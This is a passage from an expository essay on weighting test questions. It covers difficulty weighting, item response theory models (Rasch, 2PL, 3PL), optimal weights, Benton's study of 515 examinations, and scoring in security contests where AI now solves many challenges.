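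The derivation shows that the argument from rarity gives no support for unequal weights when it is applied to failures as well as successes, but it does not prove that equal weights are best. A defender of difficulty weighting can reply that failures deserve less attention than successes, because a strong candidate can easily misread a simple question, while a weak one is unlikely to solve a hard one by chance.

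Whether this is true depends largely on the type of question. Suppose 30% of a class gets a four-option question right, and everybody who doesn't know the answer guesses blindly. Then about 7% of the class knows the answer and 23% guesses it correctly, so more than three-quarters of the right answers are guesses. The 1 − p formula still gives each of those guesses 0.7 points. If 90% get a question right, fewer than one right answer in twenty is a guess, but each right answer earns only 0.1 points. On multiple-choice tests, then, the formula tends to give the most credit for the questions with the highest share of lucky answers. The defender's reply is much stronger for security contests, where a flag is usually far too long to guess.

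### Measuring ability and rewarding achievement

Arguments for difficulty weighting often mix two aims: measuring ability as precisely as possible and rewarding achievements that seem valuable. Nurjanah and colleagues, for example, describe their scores as both a more accurate picture of proficiency and a fair reward for pupils' cognitive effort.

Their evidence for the accuracy of difficulty weighting is weak. Estimating ability directly with the Rasch model gave only eight different scores for the 268 answer patterns in their data, and 211 of those patterns received a grade of C. Difficulty weighting spread the grades much more evenly. They take this as a sign that it distinguishes pupils better, and Yaşar and colleagues also say that their weighted scores show more of the differences between individuals. But adding a random number to every mark would spread pupils out too. If the Rasch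 model is right, the number of correct answers already contains all the information the test provides about a pupil's ability, so the extra distinctions are noise.

The number 3 in their method is another problem. Before rescaling, a pupil gets 3 points plus the question's difficulty for each question solved. The larger this constant is, the closer the questions come to having equal weights. With 3, the hardest question is worth 1.6 times as much as the easiest, and with 2 it would be worth 2.2 times as much. Nurjanah and colleagues chose 3 because difficulties usually lie between −3 and +3, but they admit that they can't be certain it is the best choice. The zero of the difficulty scale is itself a convention, so no one can tell from the pupils' answers which constant measures ability best.

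Stanley and Wang's objection applies to this first aim because it concerns what can be inferred about a candidate from passes and failures. It is much weaker against rewards. An organiser who offers a large prize for the hardest challenge doesn't need to claim that the teams that failed it are weak, only that they haven't won the prize. The gap between passing and failing is as large as before, but the organiser wants it to be large.

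Some security contests now openly weight challenges to reward what their organisers want to honour. Writing on behalf of the security company OtterSec, Debono (2026) says in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI now solves most challenges in the usual format at the first attempt. KalmarCTF and LakeCTF responded by making their scoring curves steeper, so that if AI can solve everything else, a team can win with a single challenge that took human skill. Debono doubts that this will work for long, because the models keep improving.

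A scheme that rewards difficulty still needs a good account of what deserves credit, and the rarity of correct answers is only a rough guide. Few people could name the winner of an obscure chess tournament in 1911, but an examiner wouldn't necessarily want to give extra marks for knowing it. In security contests, the most obvious examples of challenges that are hard for AI are "guessy" ones, according to experienced players quoted in Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). Human players don't usually enjoy these challenges, but dynamic scoring will still award many points for them if few teams solve them. In some examinations, the easy questions are more valuable. A medical school might reasonably care more that a future doctor recognises a common emergency than a rare syndrome.

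Using difficulty only to break ties is a modest compromise. Candidates would be ranked by the number of right answers, and the 1 − p score would decide between those with the same number. Ben would finish ahead of Ana but could not overtake anybody with four right answers. As a measurement this might be little better than drawing lots, but it would at least reward right answers to harder questions. Many contests break ties by speed instead.

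### What candidates do when they can see the points

Rewards for hard questions can encourage people to attempt them only if people know about the rewards beforehand. Under the 1 − p formula, as in Indonesia in 2018, nobody knows the weights until the test is over. Candidates can see points printed in advance, but these rest on the setter's judgement. *Optimal Weighting for Exam Composition* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2018) describes a typical example, in which the instructor gave multiple-choice questions 3 points each and analytical exercises 10, based on a rough idea of their difficulty and length.

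The bonus for hard questions may have to be very large before it changes which questions people attempt. Suppose a contestant has thirty minutes left. They can almost certainly solve each easy problem in five minutes, while a hard one would take all thirty and they would have an even chance of solving it. The hard problem matches six easy ones in expected points only if it is worth about twelve times as much as a single easy one. If it is worth less, a contestant who wants the highest expected score should keep solving easy problems as long as any remain.

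Include Security reports that at BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest, the hardest challenges were worth up to ten times as many points as the easiest. In 2025 almost half the players seemed to have ChatGPT open. It could solve the easy challenges, so players could spend their time on the higher-scoring ones it couldn't solve. By 2026 the top ten teams had automated the whole process. Every challenge had at least 25 solves, and sixteen teams solved them all. Those teams would have tied under any weights, so speed decided their order.

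Dynamic scoring shows contestants roughly how hard each challenge is during the contest. rCTF's *Things we will not implement*, a page from another contest platform, explains that rCTF won't hide the standings in the final hours because teams use them to decide what to work on. If a challenge offers too many points for its difficulty, more teams will try it and its value will fall, so the weights partly correct themselves.

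But the number of teams that solve a challenge also depends on how many try it. An easy but tedious challenge that everybody skips keeps its high value, and an easy problem listed last might too. In the Codeforces experiment, the organisers put the problem they thought easiest first and the others in random order, so contestants couldn't infer the difficulty of those others from their position.

Contestants can also manipulate the counts. A team that finds a flag and holds it back until the last minute hides its lead and makes the challenge look harder than it is. The *Rules* of an individual contest at the University of Maribor combine dynamic scoring with a ban on "flag hoarding". Contestants also have less reason to help each other, because each new solver reduces the points of everyone who has already solved the challenge. This incentive is awkward in a university course, though minor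 in a game.

The 1 − p formula never gives anyone a reason to answer wrongly, because its weights can't be negative. Fitting weights to data can produce negative ones, as happened when Ganzfried and Yusuf chose the weights that best reproduced the overall course grades of nine students. One question received a weight of −1.307 because the two best students missed it and several weaker ones got it right. Ganzfried and Yusuf point out that students who knew about a negative weight would have an incentive to get the question wrong, and they also tried a version that didn't allow negative weights.

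The people who write the questions also respond to incentives. TKCTF gives solvers the most points for the challenges that the fewest teams solve, but it scores student authors differently. An author gets 2,500 points for a challenge with the median number of solves, 1,250 for the most-solved challenge, and nothing for the least-solved. If authors earned more points when fewer teams succeeded, the easiest way to win would be to write an impossible challenge.

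## The case for weighting by what a question reveals

The statistician Allan Birnbaum and the psychometrician Frederic Lord argued that if a score is meant to estimate ability, each question should be weighted by how much the examiner can learn about ability from the answer.

### The best weight for a question

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, supplies most of the mathematics. Take a group of people who all have the same ability θ. Their average weighted total is Σ wᵢPᵢ, where Pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question i at that ability. If their ability rises slightly, the average total rises at the rate Σ wᵢPᵢ′, where Pᵢ′ is the slope of the item curve at θ. Luck also spreads their totals out. Item response theory assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated among people of equal ability, so the covariances are zero and the variance is Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). Birnbaum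 combined the two sums into a quantity called information:

I(θ) = (Σ wᵢPᵢ′)² / Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

Information is high when the total score depends strongly on ability and weakly on luck. On a long test, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√I, where I is the information, so an examiner needs four times the information to halve it.

The best weights are those that make I as large as possible. The derivative of log I with respect to one weight wᵢ is

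2Pᵢ′ / Σ wP′ − 2wᵢPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) / Σ w²P(1 − P)

At the maximum this is zero for every question. The two sums are the same whichever question we look at, so they only scale all the weights up or down together, which can't change anybody's rank. That leaves

wᵢ = Pᵢ′ / (Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ))

The best weight is the slope of the item curve divided by the variance of the answer.

### Why difficulty drops out when nobody can guess

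Under the 2PL, the slope of the curve is aP(1 − P). Dividing by P(1 − P) leaves only a, the discrimination, so b, the difficulty, drops out. Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004), in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, credit Lord with showing in 1980 that the best weights for items scored right or wrong equal their values of a. This holds as long as there is no guessing.

A very easy question should count as much as one pitched at the right level. It hardly separates two average pupils, since both will nearly always pass it, but for the same reason it adds hardly any luck to their totals. Signal and noise shrink in the same proportion, so changing the question's weight would gain nothing.

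The same result follows from comparing whole sets of answers. If the five questions in Ana and Ben's test have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −2.2, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 2.2, an average test taker, at θ = 0, has a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of answering them correctly. The probability of Ana's set of answers divided by the probability of Ben's is e raised to the sum of the difficulties Ben solved minus the sum of those Ana solved, which is e^6.1, or about 446. Ability does not appear in this ratio, so Ben's answers are about 446 times rarer than Ana's at every level of ability. Their rarity therefore gives the examiner no reason to think him either stronger or weaker than Ana.

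If the questions discriminate unequally, the tie breaks. If the two hardest have a = 1.5 and the rest have a = 1, Ben scores 4 and Ana scores 3. If the two easiest have a = 1.5 instead, Ana wins 4 to 3. Birnbaum gives an extreme example with four questions whose discriminations are 100, 100, 1 and 1. The possible totals are 0, 1, 2, 100, 101, 102, 200, 201 and 202, so the two weak questions only break ties.

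Real questions also differ, though much less than that. Birnbaum cites an internal ETS report that correlated each item with the total score on five tests of English taken by 3,805 people. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items, the correlations ran from about 0.31 to 0.67. Their standard deviation within each test was around 0.1, at least five times what sampling error would produce. An examiner who gives every such item one point loses some information.

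### What guessing does to hard questions

On a multiple-choice test, let L stand for the item curve as it would be without guessing. The 3PL then gives

P = c + (1 − c)L

P′ = (1 − c)aL(1 − L)

1 − P = (1 − c)(1 − L)

Dividing P′ by P(1 − P) gives a best weight of aL/P.

If people either know the answer, with probability L, or guess, then L/P is the share of right answers that come from knowledge. The best weight is therefore the discrimination, marked down by the proportion of right answers that are lucky. (Birnbaum mentions this account of what test takers do but points out that the model could fit the data even if the account were wrong.)

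The table shows how this works for somebody at θ = 0, when every question has a = 1 and c = 0.25.

| Difficulty b | Chance of knowing, L | Chance of a right answer, P | Best weight, L/P | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.076 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.028 |

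The hardest question should get little more than a third of the weight of the easiest. In a class where everybody had this ability, the 1 − p formula would instead give it about seven times the weight of the easiest. When guessing is possible and the questions discriminate equally, weighting by difficulty reverses the correct order of the weights.

Greater discrimination doesn't necessarily give a hard question more weight. With b = 2 and a = 3, the weight at θ = 0 falls to about 0.03. An average test taker almost never knows the answer to such a question, so nearly all the right answers at that level are guesses.

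### Scoring Ana and Ben

Now suppose the five questions are multiple-choice, with the same difficulties and discrimination as before and a guessing parameter of 0.2. Guessing raises an average test taker's chances of answering correctly to 92%, 76%, 60%, 44% and 28%. The chance on the hardest question was 10% without guessing.

Five answers are very little evidence, so it helps to add what the examiner knew beforehand. *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (Samejima, 1969) describes how to do this. The examiner multiplies the probability of the answers at each ability by the share of people expected to have that ability, then takes the ability with the highest product. Here the examiner expects abilities to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

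The product peaks where the slope of its logarithm is zero. With a = 1, a wrong answer contributes −L to that slope, a right answer contributes L/P − L, and the prior contributes −θ. The condition is therefore

(sum of L/P over the right answers) − (sum of L over all five questions) − θ = 0

At θ = 0, the weights L/P are 0.98, 0.92, 0.83, 0.68 and 0.36 from the easiest question to the hardest. The weights for Ana's three right answers add up to 2.73, and those for Ben's add up to 1.87. The sum of L is 2.50 for both, so Ana's balance is positive and Ben's is negative. This means that her estimate lies above 0 and his lies below it. Trying other values of θ gives the estimates.

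| θ tried | Sum of L | Ana's right answers | Ana's balance | Ben's right answers | Ben's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.73 | +0.23 | 1.87 | −0.63 |
| 0.14 | 2.62 | 2.76 | about 0 | 1.95 | −0.81 |
| −0.51 | 2.07 | 2.59 | +1.03 | 1.56 | about 0 |

The most probable ability is about 0.14 for Ana and −0.51 for Ben. Brazil's ENEM would put them in the same order.

The whole gap comes from guessing, since both would get 0.27 with c = 0 and everything else unchanged. Guessing makes the ratio between the probabilities of their papers depend on ability. People who know nothing are equally likely to produce either paper, because each takes three lucky guesses and two unlucky ones. Ana's paper is about 120 times as likely as Ben's at θ = 0 and about 340 times as likely at θ = 2. A paper like Ben's is therefore relatively more common among weaker candidates.

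Without the prior, Ben would have no finite estimate, because no level of ability makes his pattern of right and wrong answers more likely than pure guessing does. Somebody guessing at every question would produce that pattern 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.14% for somebody of average ability. An examiner should still hesitate to say that Ana is abler than Ben, because each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9, which is more than the difference between the two estimates.

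### Difficulty matters more when choosing questions

With the best weights, the information in a test is the sum of P′²/(P(1 − P)) over its questions, so each question has its own information value. Under the 2PL, this value is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the test taker's ability equals the question's difficulty and falls as the gap between them grows.

A question's information helps the examiner decide whether to ask it, while its weight determines how much to count the answer. In the table for c = 0.25, the question with b = −2 has the highest weight but only half the information of the question with b = 0. The examiner learns a lot if an average test taker gets this very easy question wrong, but that seldom happens. Its information is low because the examiner usually sees a right answer and learns almost nothing from it.

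The choice of questions can greatly affect how long a test needs to be. Suppose an examiner wants a standard error of 0.3, which takes about 11.1 units of information. Without guessing, 45 questions with a = 1 are enough if their difficulty matches the test taker's ability, but 106 are needed if they are all two units too hard or too easy. Guessing with c = 0.25 raises the minimum to 72. The most informative questions are then about 0.3 units easier than the test taker's level, because guessing reduces the information from harder questions more.

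Adaptive testing exists because no single set of questions can match everybody's ability. Lord (1967), in *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test Using Birnbaum's Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, considered "branched" tests, in which the next questions depend on earlier answers. Samejima described how a computer could run an adaptive test. It would estimate ability from the first few answers, search the library for the question with the most information at that estimate, ask it, and estimate again.

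For example, suppose the computer has a large library of questions with a = 1 and no guessing, and uses the same normal prior. It starts with a question at b = 0. A right answer moves the estimate to 0.40, so the next question has b = 0.40. Another right answer raises the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. Samejima's *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing* also connects the method to the standard error, which an examiner can use to decide when to stop. Everyone's score can then be about equally precise, though some people will answer more questions than others.

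Difficulty affects scores again when people answer different questions, as on the adaptive SAT. Harder questions lower the sum of L in the formula for Ana and Ben, so the same number of right answers gives a higher estimate, but no individual hard question earns a bonus.

### Strong candidates who slip

Nurjanah and colleagues assumed that a pupil who solves hard questions but misses easy ones has made careless mistakes. If they are right, the 3PL is unfair to Ben, because it accounts for lucky guesses by weak candidates but not for careless mistakes by strong ones. On the five-question test, a candidate who misses only the hardest question gets an estimate of 0.62, while one who misses only the easiest gets 0.24.

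A fourth parameter, d, can correct this. It caps the probability of a right answer somewhere below 1, so even the most able people sometimes get the item wrong. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* describes d as a measure of carelessness that is specific to the item. If d is 0.95, people who know an answer still get it wrong one time in twenty. Ben's estimate then rises from −0.51 to −0.19, while Ana's barely moves, from 0.14 to 0.16. Ana stays ahead, but the gap between the two candidates, who both have four right answers, shrinks from 0.65 to 0.35. A small allowance for slips therefore makes a considerable difference on a test this short.

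On real tests it seems to matter less. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added the parameter to the 3PL and compared the two models on four data sets. The parameter improved the fit in only two of them, and the students' ability estimates generally didn't change. Longer tests probably help, because one slip among dozens of answers has little effect on the estimate.

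Slips can justify weighting by difficulty. If people can slip but not guess, the best weight is a multiplied by the share of wrong answers that come from not knowing, which gives a(1 − L)/(1 − dL). With a = 1, d = 0.95 and θ = 0, an easy question with b = −2 gets a weight of 0.73 and a hard one with b = 2 gets 0.99. Harder questions should therefore count for somewhat more on a test with written answers, where guessing correctly is nearly impossible and careless mistakes are common. This is a better argument than the rarity of correct answers, but it supports only a modest bonus.

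Samejima found a deeper problem with the claim that a question's difficulty doesn't affect its weight. Before the logistic curve became popular, psychometricians used the normal ogive, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Birnbaum notes that the two curves, suitably scaled, differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, but they can rank people differently. Samejima took five questions with equal discrimination and difficulties from −2 to 2, and compared all ten ways of getting three of them right. The logistic curve gave all ten the same ability estimate, about 0.52. The normal ogive gave estimates from 0.07 to 0.67, with Ana's pattern second from the top and Ben's second from the bottom, even though neither model allowed for guessing.

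The normal ogive's rankings also seem to follow two opposite principles. Among people who solve only one question, it ranks highest whoever solved the hardest, but among people who miss only one, it ranks highest whoever missed the hardest. On a five-question test, solving the four hardest questions therefore scores lower than solving the four easiest. Samejima reports that many people accept the first ranking and object to the second.

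Samejima's alternative for tests with free responses was a lopsided curve, the square of the logistic L. Its best weight is 2a/(1 + L), apart from a constant scaling factor, so a question far above the test taker's level counts twice as much as one far below it. With the same five values of b and the same prior, it gives 0.73 for Ana and 1.10 for Ben. Samejima's reason is the familiar one that slips on easy problems are more common than lucky successes on hard ones. Samejima later built a family of such curves in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models* (2000), in which the ordinary logistic marks the transition between two opposite principles of ranking.

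Weighting by information doesn't by itself settle how difficulty should count, because the answer depends on the shape of the item curve, including its far ends, where examiners usually have the least data. When two models fit equally well and there is no other objective reason to prefer one, Samejima suggests choosing partly by which way of scoring seems more reasonable. This requires some of the judgement about which answers deserve credit that the mathematics was supposed to replace.

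### Weights that depend on the test taker

Under the 3PL, the best weight for a question depends on the candidate's ability. In the example with c = 0.2, a right answer to the hardest question has a weight of 0.25 at Ben's estimated level, 0.39 at Ana's and 0.92 for somebody at θ = 3. This looks circular, because the examiner needs to know a candidate's ability to choose the weights used to estimate it. It also looks unfair, because the same answer is worth more to a strong candidate.

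The circularity is harmless in practice. A computer can try different abilities until it finds one that fits, recalculating the weights each time, as in the table for Ana and Ben. An examiner who only needs to separate passes from failures can avoid the circularity by using the weights that are best at the pass mark. If the parameters are known from earlier testing, the examiner can print those weights beside the questions, and candidates can add up their own scores. Scores are then less precise for people far from the pass mark, where precision matters least.

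The charge of unfairness is harder to answer. The varying weights make sense as evidence, because a right answer from a strong candidate is less likely to be a guess. But Wright (1995), in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation*, objects that the 3PL imposes guessing parameters on everyone who takes an item, whether they guess or not. Wright would rather deal with only the few people who benefit from lucky guesses. An examiner would then have to identify the guessers, and among the first people they would suspect is somebody like Ben, who had two improbable successes and two improbable failures.

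### Weights that have to be estimated

All these calculations treat the item parameters as known, but examiners have to estimate them from a limited number of answers, and any errors carry over into the weights. In a 1967 study, Lord successfully estimated the parameters for the verbal part of the SAT, which had many candidates, but a teacher with thirty pupils couldn't do the same. Discrimination, which largely determines the best weights, is harder to estimate than difficulty. The guessing parameter is especially uncertain for easy questions, because few test takers are weak enough to need to guess.

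Some of the uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. *On Interpreting the Model Parameters for the Three Parameter Logistic Model* (2009) shows that when all the questions discriminate equally, as in Ana and Ben's test, more than one set of abilities, difficulties and guessing parameters can fit the answers equally well. It also describes two researchers who analyse the same test with different versions of the model and disagree about whether the students guess. This undermines the explanation of the scores more than the ranking. If two versions give every student the same chance on every question, they must also rank the students in the same order when abilities are estimated by maximum likelihood, without a prior. But an examiner who tells Ben that he lost marks for guessing may be claiming more than the data can show.

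The possible gains make the effort tempting. Ramsay, Li and Wiberg (2020), in *Better Test Scores with TestGardener*, criticise sum scores for ignoring how much more some questions reveal than others. They simulated the 80-question quantitative part of the SweSAT, the Swedish university admissions test. For the median candidate, about 49 questions with their improved scoring were as accurate as all 80 with a sum score. For a candidate at the 25th percentile, 23 were enough. But the simulated answers came from a mathematical model, so these figures show what better scoring could achieve if real candidates behaved as the model predicts.

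## The case for counting every question the same

Most examiners just count the right answers, so Ana and Ben get 3 each. Two theoretical results support this practice. Under the Rasch model, the count contains all the information a test gives about ability. On a test of ordinary length, even quite different weights usually rank people in nearly the same order, so choosing the weights well gains little.

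### Why the Rasch model needs only the total

The Rasch probability of a right answer can be rewritten as e^(θ − b)/(1 + e^(θ − b)), which makes the probability of a wrong one 1/(1 + e^(θ − b)). Answers are independent among people of equal ability, so the probability of a whole paper is the product of these terms. If s is the number of right answers, and x is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

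P(paper) = e^(sθ) × e^(−Σ xᵢbᵢ) / Π(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

The denominator is the same whatever the person answered. The first factor depends only on the person's ability and the number of questions they got right. The second depends on which questions they got right, but not on their ability.

Now suppose the examiner already knows that somebody got s questions right. The chance of one particular paper is then the expression above divided by its sum over all papers with s right answers. Everything containing θ cancels, which leaves

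P(paper, given s) = e^(−Σ xᵢbᵢ) / (sum of the same term over all papers with s right answers)

If Ana and Ben's five questions have the same difficulties as before, then among papers with three right answers, 54% have the same three right as Ana's and about 0.12% have the same three right as Ben's. These percentages don't depend on ability, so once the examiner knows that a pupil got three right, knowing which three doesn't help to estimate the pupil's ability. Statisticians call a total with this property a sufficient statistic.

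Still, only about one in 830 papers with three right answers looks like Ben's, so an examiner might reasonably check whether he skipped the first page or copied from a neighbour. The pattern of answers helps the examiner decide whether to trust the score, but doesn't change it.

Examiners who report Rasch abilities use a table to convert each total to an ability. On this test, the most likely ability is about −0.6 for two right answers, 0.6 for three and 2.0 for four. The conversion makes some gaps between scores larger than others but never changes anyone's rank.

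### A requirement or an assumption?

The derivation works only if all the questions discriminate equally and nobody can guess. Advocates of the Rasch model treat these conditions as requirements on a good test, because they want a comparison between two people to come out the same whichever questions the examiner uses. Under the Rasch model, if one pupil is a unit abler than another, the abler pupil's odds of a right answer are 2.7 times the other's on every question. If discrimination (a) varies, that ratio depends on the question. It is only 1.6 when a = 0.5, but 7.4 when a = 2.

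Rasch's followers rewrite or drop questions that don't fit the model, while most other psychometricians choose a model that fits the questions. The usual analogy for the Rasch approach is with weighing. If a balance shows that one object is heavier than another, and a minute later shows the opposite, it makes sense to repair the balance.

Critics reply that the data often contradict the assumption of equal discrimination. Questions discriminated very unequally in both the English tests that Birnbaum cited and the AI safety benchmarks. The Rasch model also makes no allowance for guessing, which is unrealistic for multiple-choice tests.

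An examiner who enforced the requirement strictly could also end up removing the most informative questions in the test, because a question that discriminates much more sharply than the others violates the Rasch model just as a weakly discriminating one does. Dropping a question is a kind of weighting, because it reduces the question's weight from one to zero.

The argument for equal weights is a good one when somebody is building a new test and can discard questions. It is less useful to a teacher who has already set a paper and finds that some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. For that teacher, the sum score approximates a better score, and it matters how closely.

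### Why different weights give nearly the same ranking

The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, that almost any two sets of positive weights give nearly the same ranking when applied to the sum of many variables that all correlate positively. Childs and colleagues note that Gulliksen began and ended his long discussion of weighting in *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950) by observing that weighting is unavoidable. For example, a teacher who writes forty questions on algebra and ten on geometry gives algebra more weight, even if every question is worth one point.

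A simple case shows why weights matter so little on long tests. Suppose there are n questions, all with a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation r. A teacher gives them different numbers of points, with a mean of m. Let v be the variance of the points divided by m², so that v is zero when all the points are equal. If A stands for 1 + (n − 1)r, the formula for the variance of a weighted total gives

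Variance of the count = nA

Variance of the weighted total = nm²(A + v(1 − r))

Covariance of the two = nmA

The correlation between the count and the weighted total is therefore √(A / (A + v(1 − r))). The table shows its value when equal numbers of questions carry 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, so v = 2/9.

| Number of questions | Questions uncorrelated | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
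| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

Each answer reflects both something all the questions share and something specific to that question. As the test gets longer, the shared part accounts for more of the total score. Unequal weights mainly affect the question-specific parts, which tend to cancel out. If the questions share nothing, lengthening the test doesn't have this effect.

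A correlation of 0.98 still allows some changes in rank. If the two totals follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 6% of pairs of pupils would swap places. With the same correlation of 0.2 between questions, the figure is about 10% for the five-question test and 3% for the hundred-question test. Most of these swaps are between pupils whose scores were close.

Difficulty weights can have even less effect on ranks than the correlation suggests. In a perfectly ordered class, a pupil with more right answers has solved everything that a pupil with fewer has, plus at least one more question, so no set of positive weights can change the ranking. On the five-question test, the 1 − p weights widen the gaps between the best pupils, which lowers the correlation with the count to 0.96, but every pupil keeps the same rank.

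The calculation in the table assumes that every pair of questions has the same correlation. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out that many demonstrations of this kind relied on idealised sets of items, and asked what would happen with a more complex structure. Suppose a test has 50 mathematics questions and 50 history questions, and that questions correlate at 0.2 within a subject and 0.05 across subjects. If a teacher gives 5 points to half the questions in each subject and 1 point to the rest, the weighted total correlates at 0.99 with the unweighted count. Giving 5 points to every mathematics question and 1 point to every history question lowers the correlation to 0.88.

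If the mathematics questions on a test happen to be harder than the history questions, weighting by difficulty will favour pupils who are good at mathematics. The test will then measure a different mixture of skills, even though nobody decided that mathematics should matter more.

### Decades of attempts to improve on the count

Psychologists kept looking for weights that would make scores more reliable. In 1941 J. P. Guilford published a scheme that gives more weight to items that correlate more strongly with the total score. Enthusiasm for such schemes soon faded. Kılıç and Doğan (2019), in *The Effect of Item Weighting on Reliability and Validity*, cite Phillips in 1943 and Guilford in 1954 for the view that weighting items was not worth the effort.

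Stanley and Wang reviewed the research in 1970, two years after their objection to difficulty weights appeared. According to Benton (2018), in *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection*, they concluded that studies had repeatedly shown item weighting to be "ineffective, or so slightly effective as to be impractical". They also found that its effect depends on the number of measures (n in the formula above), the correlations between them (r) and certain characteristics of the weights (v). More recently, Yaşar and colleagues found that difficulty weights made scores on a Turkish midterm very slightly less reliable.

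Kılıç and Doğan disagree with the consensus, arguing that computers have removed most of the labour of weighting, so it may be worthwhile even if the improvement is small. They simulated right and wrong answers to tests of 20, 30 and 40 questions, with samples of 250, 1,000 and 3,000 people and two levels of correlation between the questions and the ability being tested. They generated a thousand data sets for each of the 18 combinations.

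Kılıç and Doğan's method adds a person's average score, the fraction of questions they answered correctly, to each question's pass rate. If the sum is at least 1, the person should have been able to answer that question and receives a bonus on it, whether or not they got it right. The size of the bonus depends on the question's discrimination and standard deviation. Ana and Ben both have an average of 0.6, so they would get bonuses on the three easiest questions, including the two that Ben got wrong. Kılıç and Doğan intended the bonus to correct for careless mistakes.

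The weighted item scores fitted a single-ability model better than the original ones, and Kılıç and Doğan recommend the method on that basis. But the weighted total puts everybody in the same order as the simple count, provided that no question has a negative bonus. Two people with the same number of right answers receive the same bonuses, and somebody with more right answers receives at least as much in total. The fit probably improved because the method adds an amount based on the person's number of right answers to many of the item scores, which makes the items look more alike.

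### Benton's study of 515 examinations

Benton had much better data than most earlier researchers. The study covers 515 examinations in mathematics, sciences, languages and humanities that Cambridge Assessment, a British examining organisation, ran between 2013 and 2017. Each examination had at least 5,000 candidates, and the median was just over 8,000. The median examination had 30 questions and 60 marks, and no questions were optional. With so many candidates, errors in estimating the weights were too small to explain disappointing results.

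The examiners had given some questions more marks than others, so the ordinary total in this study was the sum of the marks. Benton found that an average six-mark question was about as reliable as three one-mark questions, which suggests that it carried too many marks. But when Benton gave more weight to one-mark questions and less to long ones, the median correlation with candidates' results elsewhere rose only from 0.777 to 0.778. The new totals had a median correlation of 0.999 with the ordinary ones.

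The main part of the study compared seven ways of scoring the same papers. The first was the ordinary total. The second and third chose weights to maximise Cronbach's alpha and McDonald's omega, two coefficients that estimate reliability from how the questions vary together. The fourth was Guilford's scheme. The fifth and sixth, the graded response model (GRM) and the generalised partial credit model (GPCM), are item response models that handle questions worth several marks and allow discrimination to vary between questions. The seventh used regression to find the weights that best predicted each candidate's results in all their other examinations that session.

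Those other results were also used to test every method. If a new way of scoring a chemistry paper removes some of the luck, the new scores should correlate more strongly with how the same candidates did elsewhere. The analysis excludes six examinations because one of the item response models couldn't produce a stable solution for them. The table gives the median gains over the ordinary total in the other 509.

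| Scoring method | Gain in estimated reliability | Gain in correlation with other results |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise alpha | 0.0143 | 0.0008 |
| Maximise omega | 0.0094 | 0.0006 |
| Guilford's scheme | 0.0141 | 0.0013 |
| GPCM | 0.0092 | 0.0005 |
| GRM | 0.0115 | −0.0002 |
| Regression | not applicable | 0.0116 |

The ordinary totals had a median reliability of about 0.89 and a median correlation with other results of 0.816. The GRM's gain in reliability was numerically small, but matching it by lengthening the test would take roughly 13% more questions. If the gain were real, the correlation with other results should have risen by about 0.005, but it fell slightly. Even the regression weights, which Benton fitted directly to the results they were meant to predict, raised the correlation by little more than 0.01.

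Results in other subjects may be a poor test of a chemistry score, because better scoring might measure chemistry more accurately without improving the prediction of marks in French. Benton therefore split each examination into two halves with equal marks, scored the first half in different ways and compared the results with the ordinary total on the second. In the 500 examinations where this worked without negative discriminations, the median correlation rose from 0.806 by 0.0036 with the GPCM and by 0.0029 with the GRM. Based on the gains in estimated reliability, the expected increases were about 0.007 and 0.008.

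Item response theory did better in this second experiment. The GRM beat the ordinary total in almost three-quarters of the examinations, so it probably removes a little noise. But the improvement was less than half of what its reliability estimates predicted. The results were much the same in the 326 examinations that seemed to measure a single ability.

Part of the explanation may be that a question can correlate strongly with the rest of the test either because it measures the subject well or because it tests something the other questions already cover, in which case it adds little. Benton found almost no relationship between a question's correlation with the rest of its test and the weight that regression gave it.

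The models also assume that errors are random once ability is accounted for. Simulated data are generated to meet this assumption, so removing error always looks worthwhile. Benton's results suggest that an examiner shouldn't expect savings nearly as large with real candidates as in Ramsay and colleagues' simulation.

Choosing which questions to ask had a larger effect. Benton cut each examination to half its marks in several ways and added up the marks on the remaining questions. A random half had a median correlation of 0.770 with candidates' other results, while the half with the most information under the GRM reached 0.797. This gain was more than twenty times the largest gain from rescoring a complete paper by any method other than regression.

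Professional setters wrote these examinations and would normally have removed the worst questions beforehand. A teacher's homemade quiz may well contain some bad questions, so the right weights could help more there. But one class is too small to estimate those weights, so the teacher would find it easier to reread the questions and drop the bad ones.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have recently argued about sum scores for questionnaires, where they often add up the answers to measure something like depression. The main alternative is a factor score, which estimates the underlying trait by giving more weight to items more closely related to it. The strength of that relationship is the item's loading, which plays much the same role as discrimination does for a test question.

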